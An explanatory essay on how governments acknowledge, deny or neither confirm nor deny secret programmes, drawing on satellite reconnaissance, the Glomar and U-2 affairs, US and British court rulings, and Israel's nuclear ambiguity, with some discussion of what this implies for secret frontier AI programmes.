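# When governments confirm, deny or decline to discuss secret AI programmes

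## What it means to acknowledge a secret programme

Officials have to decide what to say when a journalist, a legislator or a foreign diplomat asks about a secret military or intelligence programme. Official acknowledgement is confirmation by a government body with the authority to give it, as opposed to a leak, a press report or an outsider's inference. Officials have argued for decades over when to acknowledge spy satellites, stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons, and they now face the same choice over programmes to build or adapt advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The public record on AI programmes is short, so much of the evidence comes from the older cases.

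### Classification and special access

Under a 2009 presidential order, US officials may classify information when they judge that its release could damage national security in a way they can identify or describe. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), the Office of Government Information Services' guide for people who request government records, sets out this rule. The three levels of classification are Confidential, for information whose release could cause damage; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

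To read a classified file, a person needs both a security clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that whoever controls the information agrees that the person's work requires it. For the most sensitive subjects, officials also keep a list of the named people allowed to see each compartment of information. In the satellite programme, one set of security officers guarded the pictures under the codeword TALENT, and another guarded the details of the satellites under the codeword BYEMAN.

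A special access programme is a US classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level alone requires. When the government acknowledges such a programme, it confirms that the programme exists, and often its broad purpose, but keeps its technology and performance secret. If a programme is unacknowledged, its existence is also classified. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the government has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, and officials brief only a few members on it.

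### Confirm, deny, refuse, or say nothing

A government can confirm a secret programme with anything from a presidential speech to a single line that a press officer may use only if asked.

A government can deny having a secret programme. When the denial is false, officials usually need a cover story, a false account that hides what a programme or operation is. Before 1974, the CIA arranged for the billionaire Howard Hughes to announce that his company was building a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to collect minerals from the Pacific floor. The ship's real purpose was to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

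A government can refuse to confirm or deny that the thing asked about exists. After a burglary at Hughes's office exposed the submarine operation, a journalist asked for the records, and the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested". Americans have since called this a Glomar response, and the British abbreviate it as NCND.

A government can also say nothing about a secret programme, which leaves no answer on record to defend. Lieutenant General Lew Allen, then head of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, praised this position at a meeting of intelligence chiefs in July 1974. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974), he pointed out that the government had never acknowledged or denied its spy satellites. He added that senior officials often tacitly admitted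 the programme when pressed.

### Why a fact everyone knows can stay secret

A leak does not end official secrecy. Newspapers reported the Glomar story from February 1975, but under US records law the CIA had still acknowledged nothing, and confirming that it held records would have been its first admission. The Office of Government Information Services tells requesters that they need a documented official disclosure that courts will accept as virtually identical to the information they want. Press remarks by an official who is not authorised to speak for the agency do not count, and one agency's admission generally does not bind another.

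An open secret is a fact that is widely known but never officially acknowledged. Satellite photography was an extreme case. Blake (1978), in *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, commented for the CIA on an interagency paper that listed officials' lapses. President Johnson had remarked off the cuff in the 1960s that American satellites photographed Soviet missile deployments. Secretary of State William Rogers had said in 1972 that surveillance satellites helped to monitor an arms treaty, and President Carter had mentioned satellite photography on a radio phone-in in 1977. Yet in May 1978 Carter himself signed a directive that kept the bare fact of satellite reconnaissance Confidential and required government spokesmen to say "national technical means" instead. Acknowledgement therefore depends on a decision to change the official status of a fact, and even a president can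 mention the fact in public without having made that decision.

A committee that reviewed satellite security for the National Reconnaissance Office in 1974 argued that other governments did not have to protest because Washington had not yet told them it was photographing their territory. An open admission would force them to respond, as admissions about human spies always did. The committee also valued a simple rule of silence, because people find it easier to say nothing than to judge how much they may say. Some members, however, thought that insisting on secrecy for things in every trade journal made officials look foolish and weakened respect for the secrets that mattered. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, complained that year that officials questioned in public could either break the rules or seem evasive.

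### The layers of acknowledgement

A government can acknowledge a programme one part at a time. It can confirm the programme's existence, its purpose and legal basis, the body responsible for it, its cost, how well it performs, and whether and where it has been used.

The 1974 committee drew up a ladder of this kind, with seven options. The lowest kept everything secret. The next five would release, in ascending order, the name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites; the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance; the names of the director and deputy; the staff organisation, with budgets and personnel; and the programme offices and their contractors. The highest would lift the special access controls from everything but leave it classified.

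The United States acknowledged photographic satellite reconnaissance before the office that ran it, but that order was not inevitable. In 1974 James Plummer, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), wanted to admit that the office existed and keep its satellite reconnaissance secret. In 1978 President Carter did the reverse, acknowledging the reconnaissance but not the office. An NRO staff memo of 28 September 1978, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance*, warned employees that the president was about to announce the activity and that the office was "still not officially admissible".

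### Satellite reconnaissance: the activity, 1978

The American reconnaissance satellite programme was partly public at first. President Eisenhower wanted the existence of the Air Force project, SAMOS, to be unclassified, and in April 1961 the Pentagon's ordinary telephone directory still listed its office. President Kennedy ended this openness. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Kennedy feared that it would attack satellites too if Washington boasted of them. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, a collection of declassified papers, notes that some advisers opposed the secrecy because others could more easily portray a covert programme as illicit.

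Arms control reopened the question of whether to acknowledge reconnaissance satellites. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the Nixon administration had to persuade Congress that it could catch cheating. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird recommended acknowledging the satellites, arguing that everyone knew about them and that saying so would make the promise of verification believable. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it within days.

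Two years later Colby tried again and lost. At the July 1974 meeting, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was firmly opposed because it saw no benefit and considerable risk. Allen objected that questions about photographic satellites would lead directly to questions about the ones that intercepted signals. Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, speaking for the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services, argued instead that the admission could act as a "lightning rod" and draw the press away from more sensitive work.

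By 1978 a second SALT treaty was near, and the arms control agency, under Paul Warnke, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had become the strongest advocates of disclosure. *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification of the "fact of" US Satellite* (1978), a briefing memo from the Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement to Stansfield Turner, then director of central intelligence, sets out the arguments on each side. The arguments for disclosure were that spokesmen could make a better case for the treaty, the government would gain credibility by admitting the obvious, and agencies might put some of the pictures to unclassified use. The arguments against were that secrecy about the "fact of" was the first line of defence, and without it Freedom of Information Act requests would seek the details it protected; that the Soviet Union or developing countries might object; and that the government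 could not reverse the decision if the world changed. Blake wrote that without pictures to prove what the satellites could do, the admission was "an empty shell" that would convert no doubters.

William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11 satellite, and his trial, set for 30 October, added pressure because it might have forced the admission in court. Carter approved disclosure on 21 September and made the announcement on 1 October at the Kennedy Space Center. Diplomats told Moscow and the NATO allies beforehand, and staff prepared answers to 31 likely questions. The hard part was deciding how much to say, since any sentence about the satellites in a real context would reveal something about them. The CIA's *Public Acknowledgement of the 'Fact of' Photoreconnaissance Satellites* (1978) called it a paradox to declassify the "fact of" while keeping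 a wide range of "facts about" classified.

Six weeks after the acknowledgment, the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) recorded none of the feared adverse reactions from Congress, the public, the Soviet Union, allies or the United Nations, although a Soviet official had remarked that third countries might be sensitive. The hoped-for benefit was also small, since the public still doubted that the treaty could be verified, much as Blake had expected. Six weeks is too short to test the fear that one disclosure would lead to the next, so the dates of later disclosures are better evidence. Allen was right that the government would disclose more, but it waited until 1987 to admit that its satellites could return pictures in near real time, and until 1996, eighteen years after the first acknowledgment, to admit that it collected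 signals intelligence from space.

### The organisation, 1992, and the pictures, 1995

The government took longer to acknowledge the NRO itself, and at one point it went back to withholding confirmation. In 1973 a congressional committee printed the office's name in a report without realising that it was classified, and the *Washington Post* followed with a long article. For some years afterwards the Pentagon would confirm, if asked, that the office existed, but would say nothing more. In 1980 a consultant, Abraham Wagner, sent the NRO a paper on the options for declassifying it. According to Richelson's *Out of the Black* (2008), the NRO's deputy director apparently circled the paper's sentence about the Pentagon's practice, and the Pentagon seems to have stopped confirming later. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described the usual answer as a crisp "no comment".

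The main argument for secrecy had been that a harmless first disclosure would lead to harmful ones, which Richard Helms, director of central intelligence until 1973, called the "slippery slope". But in 1979, staff working on Stansfield Turner's reform of the secrecy rules concluded that the name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) did not qualify for classification at any level. Turner's plan ended with the Carter administration, and in 1991, writing as a private citizen, he still had to call the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency".

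The US government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1992, partly because far more of the government now used its satellites' products. The Senate intelligence committee wanted the office made public, an outside panel recommended it, and the NRO's director, Martin Faga, agreed. NRO security staff would have preferred to stay covert. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) announced the office's name, mission, chain of command, three senior officials and address. It named the programme that funded the office but gave no figure, and ended by stating that nothing else about the NRO was declassified. The 1974 committee had foreseen that staff of a newly public office would not know whether they could admit to working there. Faga told them they could not, at least at first, and managers advised them on which entrances to use to avoid the press.

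The next disclosure revealed how well spy satellites had performed and how they had been used. In 1995 President Clinton signed the order published as The White House's *Release of Imagery Acquired by Space-Based National Intelligence Reconnaissance Systems*, for stated scientific and environmental purposes. It gave agencies eighteen months to hand over the pictures from Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, and from two related systems, Argon and Lanyard. Officials had already set out the arguments in the 1978 interagency paper. Old pictures could help with mineral exploration, crop forecasts and disaster relief, and could make verification more convincing. But a photograph also reveals something about the camera, and countries that saw how much was visible might hide more or demand limits on satellites. Corona was a retired system that had dropped its film back to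 earth. The 1978 drafters thought the risk was lower for systems that returned film this way, and noted that agencies could release stored images from retired satellites.

### Who is being told

An announcement reaches several audiences that already know different amounts. The National Security Archive (2007), introducing an earlier set of satellite papers, lists the rest of the US government, the public, allies and the Soviet Union as audiences that officials considered separately. The Soviet Union, the main rival, knew most of the secret and ran satellites of its own, but rivals do not always know so much. Mahnken (2021), in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that launching a weapons programme openly lets an adversary gradually see what it has to counter, while classifying the programme delays the adversary's response.

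Allied governments may know more about a secret programme than their own voters do. When the State Department considered in 1995 whether to acknowledge signals satellites, its intelligence bureau seems to have worried about Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted the ground stations. In 1974 a few committee chairmen in Congress knew about the satellites, while most members officially did not. Courts become involved when a prosecution or a records request depends on the secret, as the Kampiles case did. Disclosures can also reach government staff who aren't cleared for the secret. In 1976 Allen worried that a paper about declassifying satellites would reveal the signals satellites to such officials. Blake worried more about former staff, because some might take permission to mention the programme as permission to describe it. The public has often already read about the programme in the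 press and lacks only official confirmation.

### What counts as a frontier AI programme

A frontier AI programme is a project, run or directed by a government, to build or adapt AI systems at or beyond the best publicly known level. Much government work on AI is more ordinary, such as buying access to a commercial model for office work. An agency may go beyond this by running the model on a classified network, training it further on secret data, or paying a company to build a version to its own specification. The furthest a government can go is to assemble its own computers and researchers and train a model itself.

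The layers a government can hide depend on where a project sits on this range. The maker of a commercial model has usually published the model's name and test results, so an agency can keep only the contract, the data, the modifications and the use secret. When a government trains its own model, it can keep every layer secret, including the model's existence. The satellite history is a closer analogy for that case, because no company sold pictures taken from orbit in 1961.

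## Refusing to confirm or deny: the logic and the law

If an agency is asked about a secret programme it runs, confirming the programme would reveal it and denying it would be a lie. The agency can avoid both by refusing to confirm or deny, but this works only if it gives the same answer when no such programme exists.

### Why the empty cases matter

Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders think there is a 10% chance that an agency has a programme of a certain kind, and that the agency never confirms a programme and never lies. It can say "no" only when there is no programme. Out of 1,000 such questions, outsiders would expect 100 to be about real programmes and 900 to be about programmes that don't exist. The agency declines to answer any of the first 100. How much outsiders can learn from a refusal depends on how many of the other 900 it also declines to answer.

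| Share of the 900 empty cases in which the agency says "no" | Refusals about real programmes | Refusals about nothing | Chance that a refusal hides a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One in ten | 100 | 810 | 11% |
| Half | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| All | 100 | 0 | 100% |

If *p* is the outsiders' first estimate and *d* is the share of empty cases in which the agency issues a denial, their estimate after a refusal is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

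The estimate stays at 10% if an agency always declines to comment, but an agency that says "no" whenever it truthfully can will reveal a programme the first time it declines. The rows in between suggest that a few exceptions do little harm, since denying one empty case in ten would move the estimate by only a percentage point. But this holds only if outsiders can't predict which cases will get a denial. If an agency reliably denies embarrassing rumours, outsiders can learn a great deal when it won't deny the next one, however rarely it denies anything else.

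If an agency always declines to comment, its refusal can't make outsiders less sure that a programme exists. If newspaper reports have already made them 95% sure, they stay 95% sure. An agency that has no programme also gives up the chance to say so.

In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, Judge Millett (2025) describes the National Security Agency's (NSA's) consistency argument. Suppose the NSA said it had no intelligence on persons A and B, then declined to answer about person C. Readers would infer that C was a target or had been in touch with one. A and B would also learn that the NSA was not listening to them.

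A truthful "no" can be useful to an adversary, even if an agency only ever gets one question. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2024) cites the CIA's view that denying it had certain records could show adversaries its priorities, resources and capabilities. By the same reasoning, a government that admitted it had no advanced AI programme would be telling its rivals that they were ahead.

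Agencies try to be consistent within a subject. According to the Office of Government Information Services, the CIA publishes a list of ten subjects, including covert relationships and the agency's spending, on which it will neither confirm nor deny that it has records. When a request covers both open and secret files, an agency may search the open files and report what it found, but refuse to say whether the secret files contain anything.

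### What the court decided in Phillippi v. CIA

Harriet Ann Phillippi, the journalist whose request gave the Glomar response its name, asked the CIA for records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to report on the sunken submarine, rather than for records about the submarine itself. The CIA replied that whether such records existed was itself classified. The trial judge read two sealed affidavits and ruled for the agency.

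In 1976 the appeals court in Washington reversed the trial judge and sent the case back, although later accounts often say that the courts upheld the CIA's refusal. Judge Wright (1976), in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency*, compared the dispute to a request for an imaginary document that read either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". Phillippi accepted that the government could sometimes withhold such a document, so the court decided only how the CIA had to justify doing so. The agency had to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, and Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge it before the judge could consider secret evidence. Judge MacKinnon dissented because he thought Congress had already exempted the CIA from disclosing its functions and the agency had nothing more to prove.

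By then the government had already backed down. Its own filings in a Los Angeles tax case had revealed that it owned the ship. In a separate suit over the same project, officials handed over almost 2,000 pages, and Judge Wilkey remarked in 1981 that the litigation had outlasted three directors of central intelligence. In Phillippi's case, the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981) reports that the appeals court let the CIA withhold the records of its dealings with the press. A requester who defeats a refusal to confirm or deny wins only the right to an ordinary argument about the documents, which the agency may still win.

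### What counts as an official acknowledgement

An agency can no longer refuse to say whether records exist once it has officially acknowledged them. To decide whether it has, American courts apply a three-part test named after *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The information already public must match what the requester wants, be as specific, and have come out through an official and documented disclosure. When the agency has refused to confirm or deny, the earlier disclosure must itself show whether the records exist.

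The requirement that a disclosure be "official" is the hardest to satisfy. Judge Garcia (2024), in *James G. Connell, III v. Central Intelligence Agency*, sets out who can speak for an agency: the agency itself, another part of the same department, the president, or someone the president has authorised to do so. Statements from anyone else don't count, however well informed they are. In a 1999 case, the CIA could still refuse to say whether it had a certain man's employment file, even though the government's personnel office had stated that it did. Courts have also refused to treat statements by Congress, foreign governments or former employees as the CIA's own, even when the CIA reviewed what a former employee planned to publish. The judges reason that a confirmation from the agency would remove the doubt that remains when anyone else makes the claim.

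Courts are almost as strict about whether the information requested matches what has already been disclosed. A director of the CIA once read to Congress from dispatches about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, an assassinated Colombian politician, and the court held that he had acknowledged only those dispatches. A letter on CIA letterhead gave the dates of service of Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, and a member of Congress published it in the Congressional Record. A court in New York still held that the CIA had not officially disclosed the dates.

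### Drones, a tweet and a murder

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about drone strikes. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, because an answer would show whether it was involved in the strikes or interested in them. By the time an appeals court ruled on the refusal, President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all spoken publicly about American drone strikes, though none had said that the CIA held records about them. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the appeals court in Washington rejected the refusal because it found it hard to believe that an intelligence agency had no interest in the strikes. In Garcia's later account of the decision, the official statements did not have to match the secret exactly, because they had removed the agency's reason for refusing. Three years after the ruling, according to the ACLU's *Petition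 for a Writ of Certiorari*, the same court let the government withhold all the records.

A president's words did not have the same effect in a case about Syria. In July 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that President Trump had ended a covert CIA programme to arm Syrian rebels. Trump complained on Twitter that the paper had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The *New York Times* asked the CIA for its records of the programme, and the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Judge Walker (2020), of the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the agency in *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency*. He thought Trump might have been repeating the *Post*'s claims to attack them, and noted that the tweet did not mention the CIA. He also rejected the argument that a president can declassify something by accident,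 because declassification must follow set procedures.

Chief Judge Katzmann dissented, saying that the only logical reading of the tweet was as an admission that the payments existed. A federal trial judge in Washington had already read it the same way. Katzmann added that little was at stake, because the CIA could still have argued for withholding any records it had. He seems right about the tweet's plain meaning, but the majority has a stronger argument when it says that the payments could have come from another agency. Carter had mentioned satellite photography on the radio while it was still officially secret, and the Syrian ruling gives later presidents much the same freedom to talk about a programme without officially acknowledging it.

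The third case began with a denial by the State Department. After assailants killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018, a department spokesman said "definitively" that the United States had not known in advance of his disappearance, but added that he could not comment on intelligence. When American intelligence agencies learn of a plan to kill someone, they have a duty to warn that person and must keep records. Two press freedom groups asked for any such records about Khashoggi, and four agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had them.

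The Committee to Protect Journalists argued on appeal that the State Department had already disclosed that the agencies had no such records, because if the United States knew nothing of the plot, no agency could have had a duty to warn. Judge Katsas (2021), in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, assumed for the sake of argument that the department's statement was specific enough and matched the information requested. He still ruled for the agencies, because the State Department has no authority over any of them. Otherwise, he wrote, any department with an intelligence office could bind every other agency by talking about what "the United States" knew. The court also accepted that either answer would reveal something. Confirming that records existed would show that an agency had been able to learn of the plot, and might show a plotter which of his conversations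 it had overheard. Denying that they existed would reveal a gap in the agency's intelligence.

A spokesman for one part of the government told the public that there had been no warning, but under the ruling, the agencies best placed to know did not have to confirm this. If the spokesman was wrong, their refusal kept the mistake from coming out.

### Connell v. CIA and the disagreement between courts

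In the next case, the court had to decide whether strong unofficial evidence can defeat a refusal to confirm or deny. James Connell represents a Guantánamo Bay detainee whom the CIA had held before transferring him and thirteen others there in September 2006. In 2014 the Senate intelligence committee reported that the fourteen had "remained under the operational control of the CIA" after they arrived. Connell asked the CIA for records about that control over a five-month period. The agency gave him two documents that were already public and identified a third but withheld it. It refused to confirm or deny that it had any other records.

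Connell first argued that the CIA had acknowledged its role because it had commented on the Senate report and helped review it for release. The court replied that the report's words were still the committee's. The documents the CIA had released did not help him either, since one stated that the Defense Department had sole control of the detainees.

Even without an official acknowledgement, an agency's reasons for refusing must be "logical or plausible". Connell's second argument was that a court should weigh all the evidence when deciding whether they are, including the Senate report and the testimony of the officer who had commanded the camp. If all the public evidence showed that the records existed, he argued, the CIA could hardly claim that admitting it would reveal a secret. In August 2024 the court rejected this as an "end-run" around its rule on official acknowledgement. Only official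 statements can undermine an agency's reasons, as they had in the drone case.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had taken a different view in *Florez v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Judge Straub, 2016). Sergio Florez had asked the CIA for records about his father, who had served as a Cuban diplomat. FBI files about the father became public during the appeal, and the court held that they were relevant to whether the CIA's refusal made sense, even though the FBI cannot speak for the CIA.

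The two courts are less divided than the ACLU suggested when it called this a clear split in its petition to the Supreme Court. The judges in *Florez* only told the trial court to consider the FBI files, and did not find that the files defeated the refusal. Four years later, in the case about Trump's tweet, the same court read *Florez* narrowly and said that another agency's disclosures can sometimes be relevant. Still, the two courts would give different answers to a requester who had only unofficial evidence, however good it was. The Supreme Court declined to hear Connell's case on 30 June 2025, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Connell v. CIA*, so both rules still stand.

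The Washington rule is easiest to defend when the feared harm is diplomatic. If outsiders are already nearly certain of a fact, they learn little from an official confirmation, but it can still force a foreign government to respond in public. The committee that reviewed satellite secrecy in 1974 relied on this kind of harm. The rule is harder to justify when the claimed harm is that an adversary would learn something, because the adversary can read the Senate report too. The CIA did not have to show which kind of harm it feared, because it relied on a law protecting intelligence "sources and methods" that, unlike the classification order, does not require an agency to identify any damage.

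### Refusing without looking

In July 2025 the appeals court in Washington affirmed that an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has records without first searching for them. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, a nonprofit group, had asked six agencies for records about 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. It wanted to know whether the agencies had collected the members' messages as these crossed the internet's main cables, or had revealed the members' names in reports that would normally hide them. All six refused to confirm or deny that they had such records, and none searched for any.

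The group argued that the law requires a reasonable search. Millett answered that a search is only a step towards releasing or withholding documents, and serves no purpose if the agency could never report the result. This fits the consistency argument well, because an official who has not looked cannot give anything away by tone or delay. But it also means nobody has to find out whether a particular refusal hides something. The judges decide based on affidavits about what an answer would reveal, which need not include the answer itself.

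The group also relied on rules that require officials to mark classified information and set a date for declassifying it. According to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), the court held that the marking rules apply to documents, whereas the fact at issue was an official's judgement that any answer would do harm. It also held that a declassification date could be set later.

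The group also argued that the agencies must at least have general policies on revealing legislators' names, and that these could not all be secret. The court rejected this argument because the request, as worded, covered only records about named people. The Office of Government Information Services advises people who receive such a refusal to consider asking again in broader terms, since a broader request may cover something the agency has already acknowledged.

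### How often agencies refuse

Agencies do not generally publish figures for these refusals. *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes an attempt to count them. Beginning in the summer of 2022, the committee, which gives legal help to journalists, sent a records request to every federal department, agency and component. It asked for letters sent between fiscal years 2017 and 2021 that contained the phrases usually used in such refusals, or simply for the number of refusals each year and their legal grounds.

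By January 2024, nearly 300 agencies or components had replied. About a third had issued at least one refusal, and together they reported more than 5,000, or about 1,000 a year. The NSA reported more than 2,700, followed by the Air Force's investigations office with 608, the US Marshals Service with 282 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 202.

The true total must be higher, because the FBI rejected the committee's request, the CIA had not completed its reply, and figures from the State Department and much of Homeland Security were also missing. The figures also combine refusals made for different reasons. The NSA cited only classification and secrecy laws. At the other agencies, 79% of refusals cited the exemption for law enforcement records and 66% the one for personal privacy, with many citing both. A typical refusal outside the NSA probably protects someone from the suspicion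 that investigators have a file on them, rather than concealing a secret programme.

The ACLU found the word "Glomar" in 608 federal court decisions, 455 of them from the previous fifteen years, and took this as a sign that agencies had come to overuse the answer. The Reporters Committee's figures are fairly steady from year to year, but they cover a shorter and later period. To use the table above, an outsider would need to know how many refusals concerned files that did not exist. Neither count can show this, and agencies have good reason to hide it.

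### British practice and the Apple case

British officials give the same "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) answer in Parliament, to the press, in court and in response to records requests. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to know whether a public body holds the information they want, separate from the right to see it. The Act removes the right to know whether the information is held where national security requires it, and does not cover the main intelligence agencies.

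The best-known British defence of the practice comes from a 2003 case in Northern Ireland. Newspapers had named Freddie Scappaticci as an army agent inside the Irish Republican Army. He denied it and asked a minister to confirm his denial, but she refused. Lord Chief Justice Carswell upheld her decision. He reasoned that if the government cleared one man, people would take its silence about the next as proof that he was an agent, and he could be killed. This risk, shown in the last row of the table, is a much stronger reason for consistency than an agency's wish to avoid awkward questions.

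British judges do not automatically accept a refusal to confirm or deny. In a 2014 case about two men under counterterrorism controls, Lord Justice Maurice Kay said that this policy was not a legal principle and that the government had to justify it like any other departure from normal procedure. Courts can also hear a case on assumed facts, where they suppose that the claimant's account is true and decide whether the conduct would be lawful, so the government never has to say whether it happened. Ministers sometimes abandon the policy themselves by publicly acknowledging a surveillance power they had kept secret.

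The limits of refusing to confirm or deny became clearer in 2025. In February the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to data that customers had encrypted in Apple's online storage. British law lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of giving such access. The company may not reveal that it has received one. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny the report. Later that month Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers and said only that it could no longer offer it in Britain.

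Apple also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted the tribunal to keep secret even the existence of the case and the names of the parties, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. Lord Justice Singh and Mr Justice Johnson did not accept that publishing these bare details would harm national security, and they said it would have been extraordinary to hold the hearing without the public knowing it had taken place. They were careful not to say whether the press reports were accurate. The Home Office could therefore go on refusing to confirm that the notice existed, but it could not hide its court case with Apple over its power to issue one.

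In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October newspapers reported a new order, which covered only British customers' data. The Home Office still declined to confirm or deny any notice, although the US government had publicly described the first order and Apple had changed its product. Many AI programmes also depend on private companies, and a government that declines to comment may be unable to stop the companies or allies it depends on from revealing what it won't discuss.

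### Records requests about AI

There appears to be no public example so far of an agency answering a request about an AI programme by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because agencies send these refusals in private letters, and the Reporters Committee's count ends in 2021 and leaves out the CIA. One lawsuit seeks records about the US framework for frontier AI models. Because that policy rests on a published executive order, officials could refuse to confirm or deny records only about the parts they have not announced.

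Existing case law gives a fair idea of what would happen if someone asked the NSA for records about a model it had trained itself. A clear statement by the president or the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part, could count as an acknowledgement. A senator's remark would not, and an announcement by the company that supplied the computers almost certainly would not. General statements that the military uses AI would not help the requester much. After President Bush and the CIA's director had publicly confirmed a secret surveillance programme, the Second Circuit still let the NSA refuse to confirm or deny records about the parts they had not described.

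## Denials, cover stories and open secrets: what the public comes to believe

An agency that refuses to confirm or deny a programme at least admits that it isn't answering. Governments also give false answers, either by denying a programme that exists or by adding a cover story to explain what people have noticed. Officials can also tell a misleading partial truth, which contains nothing strictly false but is worded to lead listeners to the wrong conclusion. When a programme is an open secret, people believe the truth whatever officials say.

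A false denial works only while people think the government rarely lies. Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 rumoured programmes are real. If an agency denies all 900 false rumours and half of the true ones, 50 of its 950 denials are lies. A denial then lowers outsiders' estimate of the chance that a programme exists from 10% to about 5%. If the agency denies all the true rumours too, the estimate stays at 10%, the same as if it always declined to comment, and its honest denials no longer reassure anyone.

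### The U-2 affair

When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 on 1 May 1960, Washington had a cover story ready. NASA's *U-2* recounts that the agency announced that a weather research plane might have strayed off course after its pilot "reported difficulties with his oxygen equipment". Officials also produced a picture of a U-2 with invented NASA markings, according to Osprey Publishing's *Sunday Photo*. On 6 May a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had ever deliberately violated Soviet airspace.

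DocsTeach's *Cover Plan for Downed U-2 Flight* explains that President Eisenhower approved the cover story because he did not believe the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had survived. Powers had orders to set off a mechanism that would destroy the aircraft. Eisenhower also had a diplomatic reason. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had known about the flights for years without making a public issue of them. Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman, quoted in Deseret News' *This week in history*, writes that Eisenhower thought even a transparent lie would let Khrushchev go on ignoring the flights.

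Khrushchev first announced only that his forces had shot down a plane. On 7 May, after the Americans had committed themselves to a cover story, he revealed that he had the wreckage and that the pilot, Powers, was "quite alive and kicking" (quoted by Andrews). The Soviets also had the photographs Powers had taken. The State Department then conceded that the plane had probably been spying but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight. Eisenhower accepted responsibility a few days later. A summit of the four big powers in Paris collapsed that month. *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015), from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, attributes the collapse to the affair.

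The story about the weather plane might have lasted for years in the United States, because the public had no way to check it. It failed because the Soviet government held the proof and could choose when to produce it. The details that made the story convincing, such as the oxygen trouble, also gave Khrushchev more to disprove. Taubman thinks Washington should have kept silent or settled on one story. Silence seems the better choice, since the same photographs would have disproved any story that left out the spying.

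### Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel built a reactor near the town of Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Officials at first used cover stories, including that the site was a textile plant, and in December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. Since the 1960s, Israeli leaders have said that Israel will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. This is a misleading partial truth that depends on the meaning of "introduce". In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, told Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it.

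In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. Israel would neither test nor declare a nuclear weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to give its weapons up. Kissinger had advised Nixon that, at a minimum, Washington needed to stop the Israeli bomb from becoming an established international fact. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs from inside the plant to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him and a court jailed him, but the government still would not confirm or deny that it had nuclear weapons.

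Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The diplomatic case for this policy is that enemies believe the weapons exist and are deterred, while no government has to respond to an announcement. Arab leaders face less pressure at home to build a bomb, and American presidents do not have to choose between an ally and their policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much the silence has achieved. No Arab state has built a bomb, but Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear programmes.

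In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, accepts that the policy of neither confirming nor denying the weapons once served Israel well abroad, but he argues that it damages democracy at home. Israelis know that the weapons exist, but a military censor and a strong social taboo keep them from debating what the weapons are for, who may order their use, or whether the ageing reactor is safe. Journalists routinely cite "foreign reports" when they mention the arsenal. An open secret can therefore leave people aware that a programme exists but without almost all the information they would need to judge it.

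### Why governments deny what nobody disbelieves

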